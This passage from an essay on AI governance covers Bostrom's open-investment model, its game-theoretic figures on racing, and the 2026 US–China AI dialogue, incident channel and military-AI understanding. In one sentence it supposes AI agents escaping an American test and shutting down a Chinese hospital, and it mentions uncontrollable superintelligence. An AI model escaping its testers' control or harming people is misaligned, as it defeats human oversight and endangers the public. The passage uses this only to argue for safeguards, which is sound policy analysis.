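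A rival would then receive some of the profits and have some say over the company, which might make the rival less eager to race or to use sabotage. Bostrom wants laws, treaties and public pledges to discourage the host government from seizing the company. Some of the company's data centres could also be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its word.

In 2019 Bostrom called for an authority strong enough to overrule any state. Under his newer model, open investment, the host government could regulate the AI company or halt its work, but nobody could make a foreign government stop its own project. The world would remain semi-anarchic, though states would have weaker reasons to fight. Bostrom does not retract his earlier argument, which concerned a general ability to survive whatever people invent. The new model covers only AI in the years before full superintelligence,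 and he compares it with other plans that governments might realistically adopt.

He concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects today. Suppose a lagging state has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it races, and winning is worth 1.5 in the units of the two-state model. A race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2 per cent if the leader proceeds alone. If the state keeps its shares whether or not it races, it will stay out only if they are worth more than 1.04, which is more than it gets from the present balance of power.

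If the risks were 50 per cent in a race and 10 per cent otherwise, shares worth 0.3 would be enough. Bostrom similarly suggests that shares might persuade rivals to step back once racing looked extremely dangerous. The host could also threaten to confiscate the shares of any country that raced, which would lower the requirement in the first case to 0.28. But the model depends on investors believing that nobody will take their property.

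In a preface to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. Because it is so close to the status quo, the model could begin immediately, but it would also change less than the MIRI draft.

### What governments have agreed

The governments have promised far less. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they announced the result, which the White House called the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called the China–US AI Dialogue. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

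Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

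A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for an attack. A prompt explanation would help if Beijing believed it. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods through the dialogue as well, which might make such explanations easier to check.

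Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

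Even if both governments honour this understanding, it removes little of the incentive behind a Type-2a vulnerability, because a person can still order a first strike. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation under pressure.

Bessent said the understanding would not affect the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thinks China is buying few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to build its own. If each country ends up with its own chips and factories, a shared guarantee processor will be harder to introduce.

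In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Like the companies' own pauses, it does not restrict Chinese developers or give Beijing the right to inspect American ones.

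### Whether rivals would accept limits

Sceptics can point to the leaders' own statements. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, reports that Bessent told CNBC "We must stay ahead" and that Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

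Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that present relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the two-state model, each side may overrate its chances under these conditions and ask for more than an agreement can provide. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

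They reply that a superintelligence nobody could control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rivals, so a government could accept limits out of self-interest alone. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be reason enough to do so. Although *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found that a shared danger does not deter anyone from racing, an agreement that both sides kept would remove the danger for both.

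The reply is sound, but a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough only if governments do not value winning too highly. If winning is worth 4 and cheating brings no more than an even chance of winning, both sides will keep the agreement only if the risk exceeds 50 per cent. If winning is worth 1.5, they will keep it at any level of risk. Fearon's argument that a nuclear-armed loser would still be too dangerous to conquer may therefore help an agreement more than another warning about extinction, because it reduces what both governments expect to gain from winning.

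Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building, and add limits as political support grew. Sharing test methods and reporting incidents could be first steps, since neither requires a government to give up its lead. But more chips spread around the world every year and each one can do more, so a slow start would leave inspectors with more hardware to find and less time to catch anyone hiding it.
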